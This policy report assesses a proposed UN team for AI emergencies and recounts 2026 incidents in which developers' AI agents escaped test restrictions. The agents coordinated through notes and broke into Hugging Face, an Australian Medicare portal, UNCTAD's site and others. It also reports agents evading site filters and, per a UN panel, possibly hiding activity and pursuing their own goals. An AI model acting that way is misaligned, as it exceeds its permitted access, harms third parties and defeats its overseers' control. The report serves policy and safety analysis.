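# A Standing UN Coordination Team for Advanced AI Emergencies: Mandate, Staffing and Operation

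## What an AI emergency is and what the UN's AI bodies do now

A standing coordination team for artificial intelligence (AI) emergencies is a proposed permanent unit linked to the United Nations (UN). It would receive alerts about serious incidents involving advanced AI, verify them, connect the governments and companies able to act, and send expert help to countries that ask for it. As of December 2026, no such team appears to exist. The UN has bodies that study AI, debate how to govern it and coordinate digital policy, and member states set up all of them within the past two years. How much a coordination team would add depends a good deal on what counts as an emergency.

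### Incidents, near misses and emergencies

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or breaches security. Most of that wording follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that is separate from the UN. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's list of harms, any one of which makes an event an incident: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The paper counts mental health as health and a company's financial loss as harm to property, and says the financial and electoral systems can count as critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether a break-in that harms nobody would qualify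 under the OECD's list, so this report's wider definition includes security breaches whether or not they cause harm.

A near miss is an event that could have become an AI incident but didn't, because someone stopped it or it happened to do no harm. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as a type of AI hazard, a category that also includes standing conditions such as a flaw in a system's design or training. The difference matters to anyone who collects reports, because a near miss has a date and usually a witness, while a design flaw may go unnoticed for years.

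An AI emergency is a confirmed or suspected incident that threatens severe harm across borders and exceeds what one country can handle. The nearest OECD term is "AI disaster", which Perset and Aranda adapted from the vocabulary of disaster relief. It means a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. Unlike "AI emergency", the term covers local events and applies only once damage has been done. Under the OECD's definitions, a suspected emergency would be a "serious AI hazard" and a confirmed one would be a serious incident or a disaster. A response team needs one term for both because nobody knows which it is when the first call comes in.

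None of this settles how bad an event must be to count as "severe". Perset and Aranda's OECD article *Name it to tame it* reports that the OECD's experts and officials deliberated for more than 18 months, but it concedes that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. It also allows that a run of small incidents can add up to a serious one. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same events are an emergency, and a better-worded definition probably won't prevent that.

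The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN's own scientific advisers on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The definition applies above all to AI agents, which can plan and act towards a goal on their own, using whatever tools they have. Because it requires control to be reliable, an agent that ignores one stop command in ten would seem to qualify, even if its operators eventually shut it down. Loss of control can therefore be too minor to be an emergency, as when an agent escapes its limits for an afternoon inside one company's network. A criminal could also cause an emergency without any loss of control, by using an AI system that obeys every instruction.

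### Three kinds of emergency, and who can act

The most familiar kind is malicious use, in which a person or group directs an AI system to do harm and the system works as instructed. Criminals now use AI for cyberattacks, fraud and social engineering scams, which trick people into giving up access or money (UN News, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its first report that advanced systems may also let novices attempt harmful acts, in fields as different as biotechnology and financial manipulation. A criminal cyberattack would become an emergency if, for example, it shut down hospitals in several countries at once.

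Several parties can then act, but each can handle only part of the response. The developer of the AI model can close the attackers' accounts and search its records for other victims, unless the attackers are running a downloaded copy, which no developer can switch off. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, can cut off the machines the attackers are using. The hospitals, as the infrastructure operators, can disconnect their networks and restore their records. National governments are responsible for arrests, seizures and public warnings.

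An AI emergency can be an accident in a critical service. For example, an AI system that balances supply on an electricity grid shared by several countries could misread demand and cause a blackout that spreads from one country to the next. The grid operator would act first. It could disconnect the software and run the grid by hand, if its staff still knew how. The developer could work out what failed and warn every other customer with the same system, and the warning may matter more than the repair. A cloud provider could do little unless the fault lay in its own service, though it might hold records that explain the failure. Governments would ration power, send in the emergency services and talk to neighbouring governments.

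The remaining kind of emergency is an AI system acting outside human control. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. People stopped the activity, and it is better described as an AI incident than as an emergency, but it shows who can intervene. The developer can halt the runs and withdraw the agents' passwords and permissions. If an agent is working from rented machines elsewhere, the cloud provider can shut those down, and the operators of the systems it has entered can lock it out. A government's role is to tell other governments and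 to compel any company that is slow or unwilling to act.

Classifying an event correctly takes time. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident primarily as a security issue. Its staff concluded only later that the intrusion came from models using misaligned strategies, meaning strategies at odds with what their developers intended, to solve hard tasks. In the first hours, responders may therefore mistake the kind of emergency they face and contact the wrong people.

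The concentration of AI in two countries makes this harder. The Panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. For most other governments, the developer is subject to another country's law, and often the data centre is too. A health ministry in Nairobi or Lima could disconnect its own hospitals but do little else. The Panel also found that few countries, and not even many rich ones, have enough of the experts needed to evaluate the most advanced models, so the ministry might struggle even to describe what was happening. Such governments have reason to want a channel to the people who can act, but this does not yet show that the channel should run through the UN.

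### The parts of the UN

The General Assembly is the meeting of all 193 member states, each with one vote. It approves the UN's budget, can create new bodies and passes resolutions, most of which are recommendations. The Security Council has fifteen members and deals with threats to international peace. Its decisions can bind states, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. The Secretariat, led by the Secretary-General, is the UN's civil service. The specialised agencies are separate organisations that have their own members and budgets and work with the UN by agreement. They include the World Health Organization, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture.

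Roughly speaking, governments make decisions in the Assembly and the Council, and the staff of the Secretariat and the agencies carry them out. There is a similar distinction between deliberative and operational bodies. Deliberative bodies debate, advise or set rules at scheduled meetings, while operational bodies act during an event and so need staff on shift, working telephone numbers and the authority to use both.

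The UN already has both kinds of arrangement for other dangers. In the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University compares several of them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses a global risk for governments to consider. In food insecurity monitoring, analysts place vulnerable countries on a five-level scale, and intervention can follow once a country crosses a set level. Fournier-Tombs expected the UN's AI panel to begin like the climate panel, with a broad assessment of global risks, and it did so in its first year.

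### The Panel, the Dialogue and the Office

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 by resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 experts synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They issue one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and thematic briefs when they see a need. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments, and no more than two may share a nationality. The work is unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. More than 2,600 people applied. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

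The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* describes the Panel as "an early-warning system and evidence engine". That description is fair if a warning means telling governments where the technology is heading, but misleading if it suggests that someone is on watch for an alarm. The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, and the next will inform a meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. Its briefs come faster. The one on the Hugging Face incident, which drew on company disclosures, an outside investigation and wider research, appeared on 21 September 2026, about two months after the activity ended. That is quick for a scientific committee but far too late to stop an intrusion. The Panel itself observed in July that by the time evidence exists for a decision, it may be too late to make that decision.

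The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. All 193 member states have a seat, according to UN ODET, and companies, academics and civil society groups also take part. The first full session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the Dialogue's two co-chairs, called it the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

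Each session ends with a summary by the co-chairs. The General Assembly gave the Dialogue seven themes, which range from safe and trustworthy systems to human rights and open-source software. Emergency response is not one of them, though delegates could raise it under safety. The Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce anything, and it meets for only about two days a year.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (UN ODET) comes closest to an operational body, if only because it has permanent staff. It dates from 1 January 2025, has premises in New York, Geneva and Valencia, and answers to Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill. UN ODET's *Who we are* sets out five functions:

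- advising the UN's leaders on technology trends
- promoting digital cooperation among governments, companies and others
- hosting policy discussions
- coordinating digital work across the UN system
- supporting the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among member states on digital cooperation

The Office also coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which includes members from ITU and UNESCO and handles logistics and administration but does not direct the science. The Office calls itself the UN's "focal point" for digital issues, but none of the five functions involves taking reports of incidents or responding to them. The General Assembly did not fund such work when it set up the Panel and the Dialogue. It asked the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources" and encouraged donors to help.

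The Panel and the Dialogue are also confined to non-military AI. Governments discuss military uses separately, for instance in a group of experts on autonomous weapons that met for ten days in 2025. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, judged that many of the talks on military AI and security remained exploratory, with more effort going into defining terms and raising concerns than into concrete measures. Separating civilian from military AI makes sense for debate but is hard to do at the start of a cyberattack, when nobody may know whether a gang, an army or an uncontrolled AI agent is behind it.

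The table compares the three bodies with the coordination team as its supporters imagine it. The team would rely on contact points, which are named offices in governments and companies that are reachable at any hour and can obtain a decision. It would also keep a roster of trained outside experts who have agreed to deploy at short notice.

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Coordination team (proposed) |
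|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it produces | One report a year, plus thematic briefs | Discussion and a co-chairs' summary | Policy advice, coordination within the UN, support for the Panel | Verified alerts, links between contact points, expert help on request |
| How quickly | Yearly; about two months for the September 2026 brief | Once a year, for up to two days | No response time among its stated functions | Within hours |
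| Who sits on it | 40 unpaid experts in a personal capacity | 193 member states, with companies, academics and civil society | UN staff | Permanent duty staff, with a roster of outside experts |
| Confidential information about incidents | No channel for it in the mandate | None; the discussions are open | None among its stated functions | Reports from companies and governments, including security details |
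| Anyone on duty at night | No provision for it | No | No provision for it | Yes |

Member states have not given any of the three bodies the job of receiving an alert about an ongoing AI incident, checking it, and bringing together the people who can stop it. They could still do so, since the Assembly may reconsider the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue at its review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027, and could add a sixth function to the Office's five. The Panel would be an odd choice because its members are unpaid volunteers whom governments value for their independence. The Office has staff, but it would need people on shift, a secure way to receive company secrets, and money that the Assembly has so far not offered.

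## The 2026 breaches by AI agents and who was told

Between April and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into systems belonging to a company, a national government and the UN. The alarms came from OpenAI, the victims and at least one outside researcher. How well they managed without a coordination team is the closest thing to direct evidence on whether one would have been useful.

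### Hugging Face, May to July

The breach of Hugging Face is the best documented case because Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, while the company was still investigating, and OpenAI followed with a long technical report in August. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the tests. Once the agents were outside the test environment, they searched Hugging Face for material that would help them solve their tasks.

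The dates below are OpenAI's, except those for Hugging Face's own actions.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training, with no internet access, tries to get online and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for one another on an internal server |
| By 26 May | Agents reach the internet; an OpenAI team sees some of this at about the same time |
| 26 June | Agents under test gain administrator rights on the internal server |
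| 27 June | An alert reaches OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server goes down; OpenAI's responders find the intrusion and take the server offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
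| Around 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and begins removing it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, having also reported the breach to law enforcement |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI points to agents attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the main model involved |

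Accounts of when the breach began differ, mostly because they date different things. UN News, in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), placed the hack between May and July, which includes the agents' early attempts to get online. OpenAI dates the start of the incident itself to 8 July. A timeline in Fortune (2026), which relied on what Hugging Face had published by late July, began on 9 July. Hugging Face also revised its account as it learned more, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* noted that later edits corrected the length of the campaign. The dates that matter for judging the response are 11 July at Hugging Face, when the break-in to its production systems began, and 26 May at OpenAI, by which time there was something for staff to notice.

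OpenAI had several warnings before July's break-in. On-call staff investigated the 27 June alert and correctly traced it to a cybersecurity test and to agents using the server as a message board, but they let the test continue. On 5 and 6 July, responders cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the holes they knew about. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not realize how significant it was that the agents were communicating. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

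A coordination team probably could not have helped at that stage. It would have needed reports from inside OpenAI of small incidents and near misses, and staff who could interpret them better than the company had.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the break-in, and its staff closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. They had to be quick because the agents had gained administrator rights across several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. This timeline comes from a talk by OpenAI staff, as reported in the software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

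To work out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A team with standing agreements with the developers might have got the requests past the filters. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready beforehand, which is cheaper than setting up a new UN body and probably faster.

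Hugging Face could not switch the agents off. OpenAI kept running agents for about another week, and on 19 July some of them gained control of more of OpenAI's internal systems. That activity set off the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were either. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July (16 July according to Willison), but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. The companies made the connection only on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server name during its investigation. Each company had therefore held part of the answer. A duty desk that took Hugging Face's report on 16 July could have asked every large developer to search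 its records, which might have saved up to four days. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face but could have prevented the further damage inside OpenAI.

OpenAI publicly identified itself a day after linking its models to the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Other victims emerged later. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported on 30 July that the agents had also used accounts on four other online services, with credentials already exposed on the internet.

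Regulators played a small part. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, reports that California officials said the incident fell short of the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified European Union (EU) authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons by developers with the rest of the industry. OpenAI chose its own outside reviewers: the security firm CrowdStrike and two organisations that study risks from AI, METR and Redwood Research. Kara thinks the voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced some concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited.

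### Australia

The Australian case did less damage, but OpenAI handled it worse. An OpenAI agent accessed non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information.

The intrusion almost certainly happened on 18 June, though reports differ on the date given by Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that he said 18 June, while ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he said 18 July. Fortune's version of the Associated Press story, *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), says that OpenAI waited nearly three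 months to disclose the breach. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, which is twelve weeks after 18 June but less than eight after 18 July.

It did so by email to a government department's generic address. Five days earlier, OpenAI had said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world on such incidents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). Australian officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, the day the Security Council met to discuss the risks of advanced AI.

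By those dates, 97 days passed between the intrusion and the announcement, and for the first 84 OpenAI had told nobody in the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing that delays among officials took up some of the other 13 days. A government contact point would probably have shortened that period, but it could have helped only after OpenAI had found the problem and decided to report it. Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion either, and the government ordered an inquiry into why they had not and whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

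The email was of some use, because OpenAI passed on the vulnerability that the agent had found, and the government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised, and *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that by 10 October OpenAI had given notice of a sixth Australian government site. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October and said, "We also should have handled our response better." At the same hearing, Anthropic said that it had reviewed its records and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

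### The UN's own statistics site

UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) said that an OpenAI model targeted UNCTADstat, the agency's public statistics site, more than 16,000 times between April and June, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026). The agency said it lost no confidential information and the service kept running.

Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent researcher, published an analysis of the activity on 26 September, using data from the AI research organisation Transluce. The findings are summarised in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *独立报告：OpenAI智能体攻击联合国网站* (2026). The agents seem to have started with an ordinary task, finding public information, and turned to aggressive techniques when the site blocked their requests. They got round its filters and used methods that its operator forbids. Alex Stamos, who teaches cybersecurity at Stanford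 University, thought this was close to hacking but was really very aggressive data collection. The activity was therefore a borderline AI incident and far from an emergency.

UNCTAD says that OpenAI notified it. In response to Howard-Jones's findings, OpenAI said it had contacted the UN and offered a briefing. It is unclear whether OpenAI made contact before or after it learned of the research. The public heard about the activity only three months after it ended. UNCTAD responded by calling for mandatory reporting.

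Other cases also came to light long after they happened. On 25 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also misbehaved on the websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. MLex mentions a breakout in the spring, unreported at the time, that led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany. OpenAI has since introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour. It is still reviewing what its models did in past training and tests, so the number of known victims will probably rise.

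### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic also disclosed four incidents, between 30 July and 9 September, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. UK government testers reported a separate incident.

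In one of the four, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where in principle anyone might have downloaded it. A developer in that position can't contact the victims directly because it doesn't know who they are, a problem that didn't arise with Hugging Face or Australia. It depends on whoever runs the repository to remove the package and trace the downloads.

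Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed intrusions into three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026). OpenAI's announcement in July may well have prompted other developers to search their own records. If so, a public statement partly served as an international alert. GovAI's brief notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from developers, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. Although several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting rules by then, none of the news came through them.

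### The Scientific Panel's brief

In its brief of 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the Panel examined.

The Panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If so, better network security would not be enough, since future agents might understand the safeguards and plan around them. The Panel held that stopping this incident does not show that people can reliably control AI agents, even today.

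OpenAI sees the episode as more exceptional. Its technical report describes an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents coincided. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. That is encouraging for ordinary users but less so for victims of agents in training or testing, which run without all of those protections. The Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said this was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals, and disclosures the following week supported him. OpenAI said most of the activity it was then reviewing involved routine research tasks, not hacking tests.

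The Panel declined to predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It warned that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Supporters of a coordination team can fairly cite this assessment, although it would support most other forms of international cooperation just as well.

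### Who did the work, and how long it took

Existing arrangements were enough where the victim had skilled security staff and the developer knew that it had a problem. Both conditions were met in Hugging Face's case by 20 July, and it and the developer then settled the main facts within a day. Australia had to wait for an email, even though it is a rich country with capable security agencies. The table lists four tasks that a coordination team would take on or support, and shows how each went without one.

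| Case | Task | Who did it | How long it took | Were existing arrangements enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Alert | Hugging Face's monitoring, then OpenAI's | About two days from the break-in at Hugging Face; eight at OpenAI | Yes at Hugging Face, no at OpenAI |
| | Verification | Both companies, by comparing evidence | Four days from Hugging Face's disclosure | Yes, but slowly |
| | Warning other victims | Hugging Face (its users); OpenAI (four other services) | Users by 16 July; public disclosure about the services by 30 July | Partly |
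| | Public statement | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About three days from detection; one day from OpenAI's making the link | Yes |
| Australia | Alert | OpenAI, by email to a generic address | 84 days from the intrusion | No |
| | Verification | OpenAI and Australian officials | 12 days from the email | No |
| | Warning other victims | OpenAI, through a review of past activity | Still adding government sites in October | No |
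| | Public statement | The prime minister | 13 days from the email | Partly |
| UNCTAD | Alert | OpenAI | Date unclear; public by 28 September | Probably not |
| | Verification | An independent researcher, with Transluce's data | Nearly three months after the activity ended | No |
| | Warning other victims | OpenAI, through the same review | US government cases confirmed on 25 September | No |
| | Public statement | The researcher, then UNCTAD | About three months after the activity ended | No |
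| Anthropic, Meta and Google | Public statement | The developers | Anthropic's four cases between 30 July and 9 September; Meta's by August; Google's by September | Partly, since disclosure depended on the developers |

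## The case for a standing UN team

The proposal for an international emergency service for AI predates the breaches of 2026. It appeared in December 2023 in the *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, written by experts the Secretary-General had convened that October. The report listed seven functions that international institutions might perform, the sixth of which was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response. It argued that AI could lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction and make attacks on critical infrastructure more likely, and it did not rule out an AI system escaping control. It concluded that the world needed the means to respond rapidly.

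A table in the report divided the functions into tasks. One was to "develop and collectively maintain an emergency response capacity, off-switches and other stabilization measures", which the experts thought might take 36 months to set up. If governments had started at once, it would have been due in December 2026. The report did not specify who would hold the off-switches.

### What the UN's advisers kept and dropped

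The advisory body tried out its ideas at a February 2024 workshop, summarised in the Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance*. Participants thought the UN had an important role in defining, monitoring and responding to AI incidents, but found the scope of the emergency function unclear. They asked whether a near miss would count, and whether AI responders or transport authorities should handle a self-driving car crash.

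The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), kept little of this function. It retained incident reporting, but only as something governments might do voluntarily at a twice-yearly policy dialogue. It also proposed a small AI office in the Secretariat to support the other new bodies, talk to companies and academics, and advise the Secretary-General, but the office's suggested duties did not include emergencies. The General Assembly later made the dialogue yearly, so a government that relied on it to report an incident might wait eleven months for the next session.

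The advisory body gave two main reasons for its retreat. Respondents to the interim report had argued that functions such as monitoring, enforcement and response would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for them. Member states also showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. The experts wanted something governments could realistically achieve within a year, which ruled out an emergency service.

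The treaty objection is weaker than it looks, because the advisory body grouped emergency response with verification and enforcement. A duty officer who takes calls and sends help to countries that ask for it probably doesn't need a treaty, unlike an inspector who can demand entry to a data centre. The cost objection applies to any permanent staff, however modest their powers, and the Assembly has since offered no new money even for the Panel and the Dialogue.

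The final report also left open the possibility of creating an international AI agency later, and listed coordinating emergency responses among the agency's possible jobs. It conceded that waiting for a threat to emerge might make any response too late. It suggested that governments might start considering an agency if uncontrollable AI systems became a real prospect, or if developers released systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. Both situations seem less remote after the Hugging Face breach, although the companies did identify the agents and stop them. Wendy Hall, a member of the advisory body, now calls the need for an international agency urgent in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026).

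### Who makes the case now

Support for the idea has come mostly from outside the UN. In the same month as the final report, an international group of AI experts called on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness", according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The group included Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan, all prominent in Chinese science or policy, so the concern extends beyond the West.

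The clearest argument for a UN role is Jon Truby's *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*. Truby works on AI law at the National University of Singapore (NUS). His essay seems to have first appeared in TIME, since the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* describes a later piece as his second for the magazine. Truby argues that governments have worked on preventing AI disasters but neglected how to respond to them. They have technical instructions for restoring servers but have not settled who declares an international emergency, who speaks to the public when false messages are everywhere, or who keeps governments in contact if the normal lines of communication fail.

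Truby wants governments to agree on a definition of an emergency and a severity scale, name a global coordinator, link their reporting systems, and prepare backup communications such as authenticated radio. The definition would cover events where AI is only one plausible cause, because the first signs will probably look like an ordinary outage.

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument, drawing on its author's five years in emergency humanitarian response. Its model is the cluster system, which relief organisations developed after the poor international response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Each sector, such as shelter or health, has a lead agency that prepares for disasters and coordinates the other responders when one occurs. Several of the post's sentences match Truby's essay almost word for word,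 so it is not quite independent support for Truby.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* records a closed session of 36 experts from 12 countries, drawn from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The session was held in London in December 2025 as part of a conference called the Athens Roundtable. The report found that many organisations had plans for AI incidents that they had never tested, and concluded that their capacity to respond existed "on paper only". Supporters of a coordination team can cite it as evidence of the problem, but it doesn't propose a UN team. It presents its recommendations as ideas with notable support among participants, not as a consensus.

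### The argument in five premises

Put together, the supporters' case runs roughly as follows:

1. AI emergencies will cross borders.
2. Governments and companies must agree on contacts and triggers before an emergency, because there will be no time during one.
3. Most states lack the expertise to respond alone.
4. A link to the UN brings wider membership and more legitimacy than an alliance could.
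5. A permanent team learns between events, and a temporary one doesn't.

If all five are true, a standing coordination team linked to the UN looks like a sensible and fairly cheap precaution.

The claim about borders is the easiest to defend. In 2026 one American company's agents reached both the Australian government and the UN. The forum post also cites CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update in July 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. A few companies supply most advanced AI and cloud computing, so one flaw could spread in the same way. But the CrowdStrike failure did not involve AI, and none of the 2026 breaches amounted to an emergency. A cross-border incident can also concern only two governments, which can contact each other directly. The claim therefore supports a UN team mainly if an emergency would affect many countries at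 once, or countries that barely communicate with each other.

Truby uses precedent to argue for agreeing on contacts and triggers beforehand. The World Health Organization can declare a global health emergency under rules that its members accepted in advance, treaties on nuclear accidents require rapid notification, and police forces have 24-hour contact points for cybercrime. The Australian case also supports the argument, since a named contact point would have cost almost nothing.

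Triggers are harder to get right than contacts. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested them on ten cases, some real and some constructed. Each case goes through a sequence of questions, starting with whether AI was a cause and ending with whether a near miss exposed a weakness that others share. Five cases were escalated, two led to alerts, and three were discarded: an alleged plot involving the poison ricin, a military targeting system, and a credible warning that nobody had passed on.

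The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-backed espionage campaign. They worked poorly for near misses and harm that builds up slowly. Gomez and colleagues also found that existing laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. California's law counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The health rules are stricter and require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

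Agreed triggers would save time in obvious cases but might still miss unusual ones. Asking at the outset whether AI was a cause seems especially risky if, as Truby expects, nobody will know. Gomez and colleagues help by allowing for degrees of confidence in the answer, but somebody still has to judge doubtful cases at short notice. That need is a better argument for having trained people on duty than the one in Truby's essay.

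Expertise is in short supply, as the Scientific Panel also reported. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2026) notes that joint international assessments of the gravest risks have had limited participation, with standards and procedures confined to a few countries. Wealthy countries can also be unprepared. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* reports that China added AI security to its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and has guidelines with severity levels and a four-phase response. It urged Australia, which had no dedicated plan, to follow China's example.

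It is less clear what a UN team could do about the shortage of experts. A country also needs plans, exercises and agreements between agencies, and it must do most of that work itself. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats these as separate signs of readiness. Australia's main problem in September 2026 was that its officials were waiting for a briefing from OpenAI, not that they lacked experts. A UN team would have needed the same briefing. The team's experts would help most in a country whose own officials couldn't have understood such a briefing.

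One reason to base the team at the UN is that AI initiatives outside it have limited membership. The advisory body looked at seven of them and found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had joined none. Only seven countries had joined all of them, and China was not among the seven. Truby argues that an emergency will not be confined to one alliance, and that a UN arrangement would avoid duplication among rival coalitions and bring technical help to countries without their own. It would also limit emergency powers, which should be lawful, proportionate and open to review when they affect networks that billions of people use. The forum post gives a first-hand account of neutral intermediaries keeping emergency channels open between the warring sides in Sudan, and suggests that the major AI powers may need something similar.

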